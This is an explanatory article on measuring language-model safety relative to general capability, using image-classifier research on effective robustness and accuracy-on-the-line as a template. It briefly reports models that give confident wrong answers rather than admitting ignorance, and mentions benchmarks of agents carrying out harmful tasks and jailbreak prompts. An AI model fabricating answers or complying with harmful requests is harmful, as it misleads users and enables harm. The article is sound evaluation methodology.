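# Accuracy-on-the-line and effective robustness as templates for capability-adjusted safety measures

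## Why a better safety score may only show a more capable model

A capability-adjusted safety measure compares a language model's score on a safety test with the score expected from a model of its general ability. The idea has a precedent in image recognition, where researchers kept finding that more accurate classifiers (programs that assign a label to a picture) also did better on unfamiliar pictures, whether or not anyone had tried to make them robust. The researchers therefore introduced effective robustness, which measures how far a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

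*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) motivates effective robustness with two hypothetical classifiers. The first gets 80% of an ordinary test set right and 75% of a shifted one, which differs from the ordinary set in ways that make it harder. The second gets 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the ordinary set to the shifted one, while the first's drops only 5.

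The second classifier is the better choice for labelling the shifted pictures, and no statistical adjustment will change that. But robustness is supposed to be something other than accuracy, and Taori and colleagues consider the first classifier more robust. They argue that standard accuracy is a confounder. A classifier that has become better at recognising objects in general will usually recognise more of them in the shifted pictures too, so its shifted score rises even if it is as sensitive to the shift as before. They complain that papers on robustness typically offer a higher score on a robustness test as proof that a method works, when in many cases better performance on the standard test explains the gain.

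The size of the drop is not a good measure either, because a classifier that guesses at random on both test sets has no drop. To judge the two classifiers in the example, we need to compare them with others. If most classifiers that score 90% on the ordinary set score 85% on the shifted one, the second classifier does poorly for its ordinary accuracy. If most score only 70%, it does remarkably well, and the first may be the typical one. Taori and colleagues assembled 204 models to make this kind of comparison.

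### The same question for a language model

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, are a real example of such a pair. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a post filed under "Responsibility & Safety", reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions answered from memory, rose from 54.5% to 72.1% between the two models. The post presents this rise as improved factuality, but the newer model was also stronger in general. *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of language models, ranks it first among all models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, three broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. The higher accuracy may therefore show that the newer model is better informed rather than more truthful.

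For this pair there are measurements that help. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to each model, with the instruction to answer only when confident. They compute two quantities. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions that it does not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it does not know. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 53% accuracy, 14 points above the previous record holder and well above its predecessor. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model knew more, and where it did not know, it produced a wrong answer just as often. (The comparison is not airtight: the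 two models fail on different questions, and the newer one's failures are presumably the harder ones.)

The next model in the line changed in the opposite way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55% accuracy, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the net score rose from 16 to 33. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%. Extra knowledge cannot explain this drop, so a capability-adjusted measure should detect it.

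Among later models, the one that knows the most is still not the one most likely to decline to guess. Artificial Analysis reports that on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Most safety tests, however, produce a single score that doesn't separate ability from the rest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how closely scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks follow general capability across dozens of models. The title is their word for passing off capability gains as safety progress. They advise developers to claim improved safety only for differential progress, meaning that safety has improved out of proportion to the model's other abilities. Taori and colleagues' work on image classifiers suggests a way to measure differential progress.

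### Terms and a worked example

A *distribution shift* is a change in where the data come from. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras as one of its cases. A camera at a new site has a different angle, light and background, but the task and the animal labels stay the same. The *in-distribution (ID) test set* is new photographs from the cameras that supplied the training photographs, and the *out-of-distribution (OOD) test set* is photographs from cameras that supplied no training photographs.

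To see how two scores relate, researchers draw a scatter plot with one point per model. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, includes a recent example. The horizontal axis shows factual knowledge, and the vertical axis shows the share of a model's non-correct responses that were abstentions. All six Jais 3 models are near the top, while most of the open models in the comparison are near the bottom.

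The remaining terms are easier to follow with a numerical example. The five models below are invented, and so are their scores for general capability, truthfulness and refusing harmful requests.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Line predicts | Residual | Refusal | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| B | 50 | 43 | 41 | +2 | 47 | 45 | +2 |
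| C | 60 | 48 | 50 | −2 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| D | 70 | 57 | 59 | −2 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 68 | +2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |

*Linear regression* finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. In the table, the line for truthfulness is 0.9 × capability − 4, so ten more points of capability go with nine more points of truthfulness. The line for refusal is 0.5 × capability + 20. A line fitted across models is called a trend line, and the models used to fit it are called reference models.

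*R²* measures how close the points are to the line. It is the share of the variation in the vertical scores that the line accounts for, so it is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average. The truthfulness scores average 50. Their squared distances from that average add up to 826, and their squared distances from the line add up to 16, so *R²* is 1 − 16/826, or 0.98. Real data can fit a line even more closely. Miller and colleagues report an *R²* of 0.996 for 219 image classifiers on a replication of a standard test set, after stretching the accuracy scale.

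Spearman's *rank correlation* measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, regardless of the sizes of the scores. It runs from +1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The five models rank in the same order on capability, truthfulness and refusal, so the rank correlation between any two of these measures is 1, even though the gaps between models are uneven. Ren and colleagues use this statistic to compare safety benchmarks with a capability score, one number per model that summarises its results on general benchmarks. For scale, they note that the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correlates with their capability score at 81.2%. They count anything under 40% as low.

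A *residual* is a model's actual score minus the score that the trend line predicts for it. Suppose one new model has a capability score of 75 and a truthfulness score of 66, and another has scores of 85 and 70. The line predicts truthfulness scores of 63.5 and 72.5, so their residuals are +2.5 and −2.5. The second model scores four points higher on the truthfulness test, but lower than expected for its capability. This is the same comparison as the earlier pair of classifiers, except that we now have the population of other models needed to fit a trend line.

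A *confounder* is a third quantity that influences two others and so makes them look connected, or makes a difference in one look like a difference in the other. In the table, truthfulness and refusal rise together, with an ordinary correlation of 0.97. Someone might conclude that they have a common cause, perhaps careful safety training, when both may simply rise with capability. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) extends the method of Taori and colleagues from image models to language models that answer questions about a text, in order to remove the confounder of in-distribution performance.

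One can check for this with a *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between two scores after a third has been regressed out of both. It is computed by correlating the two columns of residuals. The products of the residuals in each row of the table add up to 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero and capability accounts for all of the 0.97 correlation.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, apply a rank version of this to tests of AI agents. They convert all the scores to ranks, regress each of the two scores being compared on capability rank, and take the Spearman correlation of the residuals. One of the correlations that remain after this adjustment is +0.72, across 19 models, between AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a separate test that uses jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's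 refusals). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they should correlate.

### What has to hold before a residual means anything

The procedure depends on several conditions that the table's invented numbers meet but real models may not. The most visible is a tight trend line. Among classifiers that detect tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. ID accuracy predicts little about OOD accuracy in this case, so the residual is close to the raw OOD score minus a constant.

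Safety tests for language models differ widely in how closely their scores track general capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which follows computer-using agents through long tasks, finds that stronger models generally behave more safely. A developer can therefore raise its score on such a test just by building a more capable model. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and a popular rating of general ability, so its scores need little adjustment for capability, at least as measured by that rating.

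The fitted line also depends on which models are included. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and another to 13 trained on a different collection, YFCC. A new classifier can look robust compared with one group but unremarkable compared with the other. Small samples can also produce misleading correlations, and many comparisons of language models include seven models or fewer. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

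Capability-adjusted safety measures also depend on which capability score goes on the horizontal axis. Image researchers could use ID accuracy, since it is the same kind of score on the same task as OOD accuracy. A truthfulness or refusal test has no such obvious counterpart, so somebody has to choose general benchmarks and combine them. Any ability those benchmarks leave out can end up in the residual and be mistaken for safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own axis rests on two tests of static knowledge and leaves out planning and tool use, so all their adjusted results hold only relative to that knowledge. If the general benchmarks themselves reward the safety property, subtracting the trend also removes some of what the measure was meant to capture.

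Even with a tight line, sensible reference models and a fair axis, a model's residual might be noise or a quirk of one test. If it reflects a lasting property of the model, it should reappear when one repeats the test or tries a related one. Any fault in the safety score also carries over to the residual. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether they are unsafe, Wang and colleagues calculate that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. A weak model that did this would sit high above the trend line without distinguishing unsafe records from safe ones. A large residual also doesn't guarantee a good absolute score. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) illustrates effective robustness with a classifier that lies well above the line but has low OOD accuracy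 compared with the other models.

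## The line between ordinary and shifted test accuracy in image models

The trend line behind effective robustness came out of research on whether image classifiers' high test scores would carry over to new pictures. By 2018, researchers had been comparing classifiers for almost ten years on the test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Developers commonly tuned their models directly on these test sets, and after enough tuning, a high score might only mean that a model suited those particular pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each collection and ran existing classifiers on it. They had already tried this with the smaller collection in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize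 to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

### Two rebuilt test sets

The new pictures had to resemble the old ones as closely as possible. CIFAR-10's creators had taken pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures organized by search keyword, and paid students to label them. Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images, matched CIFAR-10's mix of keywords, and had two team members do the students' job, which gave them 2,000 new pictures. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs from about the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for a class and selected those that showed that class. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs, ten per class.

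Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The right label was among that model's five best guesses for 96% of the original pictures and 90% of the new ones. Recht and colleagues equate this loss with roughly five years of progress.

They considered three possible causes. Chance in which pictures were drawn is too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs the sampling error is about one point either way. Developers might have tuned their models to the old test pictures, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Or the new pictures might differ systematically from the old ones, despite the care taken to match them. Separating the last two causes requires testing many models. Newer models follow a longer history of tuning on the same test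 set, so if tuning were to blame, they should lose the most accuracy and the ranking should change.

The ranking of models hardly changed between the old and new test sets. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first, and the models in 27th, 30th and 31st place kept their places. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third, while AlexNet, which made deep learning for image recognition famous in 2012, was 64th on both test sets. The old and new accuracies also fell close to a straight line. A model's new accuracy was about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points on CIFAR-10, and 1.11 times minus 20.2 points on ImageNet. A one-point gain on the old test set therefore went with a gain of more than one point on the new one, whereas overfitting should have produced diminishing returns.

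Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder, and that years of competition on the old test sets had produced real improvements. They couldn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount. They also weren't certain why the feared kind of overfitting was absent, though they suggest that standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of models for developers to select many that scored well by chance.

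### Noise in the choice of pictures

For ImageNet, much of the extra difficulty came from how Recht and colleagues selected the photographs. They knew that classifiers do better on photographs that people recognise easily. They measured this by *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its class. They had workers rate some of the original photographs too, then chose new ones whose selection frequencies in each class matched those of the originals. By their count, the average was 71% for the old test set and 73% for the new one, so the new photographs should have been no harder.

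About ten workers had rated each photograph, however, and a share based on ten people is noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About ten of 10,000 fair coins will pass. Their recorded flips are identical to those of the rigged coins, but each still has a 50% chance of landing tails on the next flip.

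ImageNet's makers had already filtered their photographs for clarity, while the Flickr candidates were unfiltered. A high measured selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency. Using a simple mathematical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the rebuilt test set is a mixture of photographs as clear as the originals and photographs only as clear as the unfiltered pool. For one illustrative choice of the two distributions, ten workers per photograph would leave 29% of the mixture at the level of the pool. Using more workers shrinks this share but never reduces it to zero.

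Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, so the new photographs were less recognisable. Selection frequencies were generally higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers, but the workers couldn't tell which test set a photograph came from. They also repeated the matching on the original data with ratings from five workers instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was causing the drop.

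To see how much of the drop remained, they reweighted the new photographs to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Using the 40-worker shares directly cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those shares are still a little noisy, so they also modeled the true frequencies statistically, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Roughly 70% of the original drop therefore came from a flaw in the matching.

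After the correction, the accuracies still fall on a straight line, but its slope is 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, instead of 1.13. It is therefore doubtful that a one-point gain on the old ImageNet test set corresponds to more than a one-point gain on the new one, but old accuracy still predicts new accuracy. Recht and colleagues had seen something similar when they built two easier versions of their test set. One included only photographs with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and the other used the ten most frequently selected photographs of each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the first and 2.1 points above it on the second, and both versions gave a good linear fit.

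All the models are tested on the same pictures, so a flaw that makes those pictures harder for every model moves the line but largely preserves the models' residuals, their distances from it. Residuals can therefore still be used to compare models even if the measured drop in accuracy is badly wrong.

### Why the scale has to be stretched

A straight line through raw accuracies can't be right over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts a new accuracy of zero for a model with 43% on the old test set, even though random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Near 100%, models have little room left to improve, so the differences between them shrink.

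The usual remedy is *probit scaling*, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% is therefore as large a step as going from 50% to 84.1%. *Logit scaling* has nearly the same effect but uses the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 90% means nine right answers for each wrong one, so it becomes the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Both scales run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a straight line fitted on them never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

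Four of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list show how much this changes. The last column gives the difference between the two accuracies after both are converted to the probit scale.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
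| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

In percentage points, the best model loses less than a quarter of what the weakest one loses, and Recht and colleagues take such differences to mean that robustness improves with accuracy. In probit units the four drops are practically equal. Whether the better models are more robust or merely closer to the ceiling thus depends on the scale. (The ranking doesn't, since stretching an axis never changes the order of the models on it.)

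Residuals depend on the scale too. The weakest ImageNet model in the study uses Fisher vectors, a technique that predates the era of neural networks, and scores 35.1% on the old test set and 24.1% on the new one. A straight line through the raw accuracies of AlexNet and the top model predicts 21.1% on the new test set, so the Fisher vector model seems to do three points better than expected. A line through the same two models on the probit scale predicts 25.3%, which puts it about one point below expectation. Someone using raw accuracies could easily have concluded that an outdated method was unusually robust.

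Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the probit scale might work. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the function that turns probit values back into shares. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's average accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), which is (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1) on the probit scale. A second test set has a different μ and σ, but probit accuracy on it is still a straight-line function of *s*. The two probit accuracies are therefore straight-line functions of each other, and all the classifiers lie on one line. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1), where σ₁ belongs to the first test set and σ₂ to the second. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1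 and every classifier loses the same amount in probit units, much as in the table.

Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation. Its central assumption is that a single number determines how well a classifier does on both test sets. A classifier that was unusually good at the new pictures, given its accuracy on the old ones, would violate that assumption. "Difficulty" here also has to mean difficulty for classifiers rather than for people. In their small experiment with people, average accuracy did not differ significantly between the old CIFAR-10 pictures and the new ones that were hardest for the models.

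### Three thousand models

Carefully rebuilding a test set produces a mild kind of shift, and Recht and colleagues had looked mainly at convolutional networks, the standard design at the time. Miller and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends. They train many models on data from one source, D, and plot each model's OOD accuracy, measured on another source, D′, against its ID accuracy on probit axes. In total, they trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 tests, including tests of copies saved partway through training.

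The models are a very mixed lot. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a picture the label of whichever training pictures match it most closely, pixel by pixel. There are also logistic regressions, random forests and support vector machines, dozens of convolutional networks, and transformers, a newer type of network. The shifts range from rebuilt test sets to real changes of place and time:

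| Training data | What changes in the shifted test set | *R²* | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (finding an object's position and orientation) | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
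| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images) | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animals), models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite images are a demanding case because the training pictures date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues also scored each model on the world region where it performed worst, usually Africa, and *R²* was still at least 0.98. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of models for tabular data, calls this linear pattern "accuracy-on-the-line" and uses *R²* to measure its strength.

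*R²* makes the fit in these plots look somewhat tighter than it is, because it compares the scatter around the line with the spread across all the models, which is very large when they include both nearest neighbours and the best networks. If the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 probit units, an *R²* of 0.995 leaves typical residuals of about 0.04 units, which is 1.7 percentage points for a model at 50% accuracy and 0.7 points for one at 90%. CIFAR-10.2 has only 2,000 test images, so sampling error alone could produce residuals of that size. A high *R²* is therefore good evidence that the models fall near a line, but it doesn't show that a one-point residual is meaningful.

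Measurement noise probably accounts for some of the low figures for the wildlife models. Their score is an average over species, many of which have ten or fewer test photographs, and the error bars are wide. Among models trained with one setting held fixed, AlexNet trained from scratch is the only one whose error bars miss the line. The wildlife models are in two rows because those pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from the rest. Miller and colleagues found no clear line for some other shifts, such as the tumour slides from a new hospital.

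### Moving along the line

Ordinary ways of improving a model do not move it off the line. Miller and colleagues tested this by varying three factors in each of three kinds of CIFAR-10 model: a low-accuracy ridge regression (a simple linear method), a mid-accuracy random-features model and a high-accuracy ResNet (a convolutional network).

The first was the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. For the ResNet these included its depth, from 18 layers to 101, and how fast it learns, from extremely slowly to far too fast. Then they varied training time by testing the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the data. They also trained on random subsets of the 50,000 pictures, ranging in size from 1,000 to 40,000. Poor settings, short training and small training sets all lowered ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy fell by the amount the line predicts. *R²* was 0.99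 in each of the three experiments. They repeated the experiments with the satellite images and found the same thing.

A half-trained ResNet therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained weaker model with equal ID accuracy. This makes the line a sensible baseline, because if longer training alone produced a positive residual, the residual would be another measure of effort or skill. Some attempts to make a model more robust also leave it on the line. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and its accuracy on their new test set was almost exactly what the line predicted.

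### What theory had led people to expect

The standard theory did not predict such a line. Work on domain adaptation, the problem of transferring a model from one data source to another, gives guarantees of the form |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ *d*, where *d* is a distance between the two sources. One choice of *d* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event.

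This guarantee is loose on ImageNet-V2. Some models lose 14 points there, so *d* must be at least about 0.14. For a model with 83% ID accuracy, the guarantee then allows any OOD accuracy between 69% and 97%. A model with 78% ID accuracy could have a much higher or much lower OOD accuracy than the first model. The guarantee narrows only if *d* is small, which requires ID and OOD accuracy to be nearly equal. On ImageNet-V2 they are far apart, but ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy closely.

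Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt version, a straight line on the probit scale gives OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. They restrict the conjecture to models trained in the standard way, by minimising errors on data from D alone. The restriction matters because a model can trivially be made to score above the line. If the best CIFAR-10 model from the earlier table guesses at random on half the pictures, its accuracy falls from 98.4% to 54.2% on the old test set and from 95.5% to 52.8% on the new one. The usual loss in that table, 0.45 probit units, would put a model with 54.2% on the old test set at about 37% on the new one. The altered model scores almost 16 points above that, although it is worse than the original on both test sets.

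## When the line fails, and explanations for it

Nobody would use a classifier that guesses on half its images, so that exception barely weakens the case for the line. But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions among ordinary models, on shifts that seem no more unusual than fog or a new camera.

### Tissue slides, near-duplicates and noise

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from breast cancer patients. Classifiers decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and they are tested on slides from a new hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% at the new hospital, and *R²* across all the models is only 0.40.

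Miller and colleagues found that random variation between training runs explains little of the weak correlation, because averaging each model over ten runs left *R²* at 0.39. The correlation was even weaker for networks pretrained on ImageNet, with an *R²* of 0.05. *R²* rose to 0.77 when they stopped each model's training according to its accuracy on held-out ID patches, and also when they randomly varied the colours of the training patches to imitate different stains. Combining varied colours with averaging raised it to 0.95. However, all the models trained on varied colours had fairly high ID accuracy, so less accurate ones might not follow that line.

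Another possible cause is the test set. Camelyon17 has only 50 slides, and the OOD test patches come from ten of them. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model that does poorly on that slide gets many of them wrong at once, and a large test set behaves like a tiny one. Miller and colleagues imitated this by making altered copies of a few pictures of airplanes and cats until they had 10,000 test pictures. With one or two originals per class the fit was very poor, and *R²* rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more. Repetitive training pictures weakened the fit much less. The experiment makes the small number of slides a plausible cause but doesn't show that it is the actual one.

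Near-duplicates can also distort ID accuracy, the horizontal axis. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, and the first version of the wildlife collection randomly split each training camera's pictures between training and ID testing. Some test pictures therefore showed the same animal as a training picture, in nearly the same pose. Fine-tuned models all had high ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy, so the line was nearly vertical. The trend reported earlier comes from a later version that splits the pictures by date. Both versions measure OOD accuracy the same way, so the flawed ID score was enough to hide the relation.

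The remaining exception, which looks like the simplest shift of all, is independent random noise added to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. It gives an *R²* of 0.44, compared with 0.99 for artificial fog. Miller and colleagues built a small mathematical model that accounts for this difference.

### A line from random directions

In their model, a picture is a list of *d* numbers, **x**, with a label *y* that is either +1 or −1. In the ID data, **x** equals *y***μ** plus Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights **θ**, adds them up and answers with the sign of the total. Its ID accuracy on the probit scale is **θ**·**μ**/(σ‖**θ**‖), which is the average total for pictures labeled +1 divided by the standard deviation of those totals.

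The shift changes **μ** to α**μ** + β**Δ** and σ to γσ. Here α rescales the signal, γ rescales the noise, and **Δ** is a random direction in which the shift pushes the pictures. Substituting these into the formula gives

probit OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × probit ID accuracy + β(**θ**·**Δ**)/(γσ‖**θ**‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the classifier's residual. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the residual is typically of order 1/√*d* and vanishes as *d* grows. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with *d* = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.03. For a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy (1 on the probit scale), the line predicts 75.8% OOD accuracy (0.7 on the probit scale). Their theorem gives at least a 95% chance that the true figure is between about 71%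 and 80%. Simulated nearest-neighbour models and random forests followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The derivation requires **θ** and **Δ** to be unrelated. An adversary who knows the classifier can break this requirement by choosing **Δ** to lower its accuracy. Training data from a broader source may also contain information about **Δ**, and a model trained on them can land above the line.

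It also requires noise of equal strength in all directions. Another simulation shows why. Each picture has 500 numbers, of which 490 have a noise variance of 0.5 and ten have a variance of 0.005. A classifier gains ID accuracy by relying on the ten low-noise numbers. The shift then adds noise with a variance of 0.125 to every number, which multiplies the variance of the high-noise numbers by 1.25 and that of the low-noise numbers by 26. A classifier that used only high-noise numbers would lose about a tenth of its probit accuracy, while one that used only low-noise numbers would lose four-fifths. Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can therefore have very different accuracy after the shift. If the added noise had the same proportions as the existing noise, every variance would grow by the same factor and the classifiers would fall on a line again.

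This explanation predicts that noise with the same *covariance* as CIFAR-10 will disturb the line less than independent noise. The covariance of a set of pictures describes how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. When Miller and colleagues tested the prediction, *R²* rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That is decent evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one artificial shift. Miller and colleagues concede that their model can't predict which real shifts will produce a line. They also don't know why the same kinds of corruption give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

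### A line from shared mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the models' mistakes and assume nothing about how the pictures are distributed. ImageNet classifiers succeed and fail on the same pictures far more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. A better model rarely fails on a picture that a worse one gets right. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made independent mistakes, this would happen on 14% of pictures (0.7 × 0.2). Among 66 ImageNet models, it happened on fewer than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for three-quarters of the pairs.

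Suppose that no model gets a picture right if a more accurate model gets it wrong, and take models A, B and C with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three get the same 60% of pictures right. Only A gets another 10% wrong, A and B both get a further 10% wrong, and all three get the last 20% wrong. On a shifted test set, the gap in accuracy between A and B is the new share of pictures that only A gets wrong. The gap between B and C is the new share that A and B get wrong but C gets right. If both shares grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models stay on a straight line.

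Mania and Sra therefore add a second assumption, that the shift changes the shares of such groups only moderately. They checked this for every trio of the 66 models. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. Under these limits, B must lie within 5.5 points of the line through A and C.

Neither assumption is enough alone. If the groups can change freely, the shifted accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which would put B 20 points above the line. If the mistakes are independent, the accuracies could be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% even within the ImageNet-V2 limits, which would put B 16.3 points below the line.

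The guarantee allows larger deviations from the line than the models show. If better models can fail on up to 5% of the pictures that worse ones get right, B could be up to 8.4 points off the line. Moving the line to the middle of that range halves the maximum to 4.2 points. On the probit scale, the largest residual among the 66 models is about one point. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, some small groups grow so much that the guarantee is weak, but the models fit the line just as closely. Mania and Sra also leave open why the models are so similar.

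Under their argument, a model could have a large residual because it succeeds on different pictures from the other models, or because the shift makes the pictures it is good at unusually common. Greater accuracy alone would not produce one. Anyone with question-by-question results could run the same check on language models by counting how often a more capable model fails a safety question that a less capable one passes. If that is common, the argument gives no reason to expect a line, though one might still appear.

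### When gains turn into losses

Both explanations allow the trend to slope downward under a suitable shift. Suppose two classes of object usually appear against different backgrounds, and those backgrounds are swapped in the OOD pictures. Relying more on the background then raises a classifier's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training source but not elsewhere. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear regression that using one more spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature behaves differently enough in the two sources.

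Teney and colleagues looked for this on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, longer training went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were so small that some plots had to be enlarged to show the pattern, so they also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range and clearly showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, alongside a rising trend among other classifiers.

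Earlier studies could easily have missed this decline. When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the decline disappeared and a vertical line remained. A large survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same pattern and no inverse trend. Many studies also keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, which excludes versions with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

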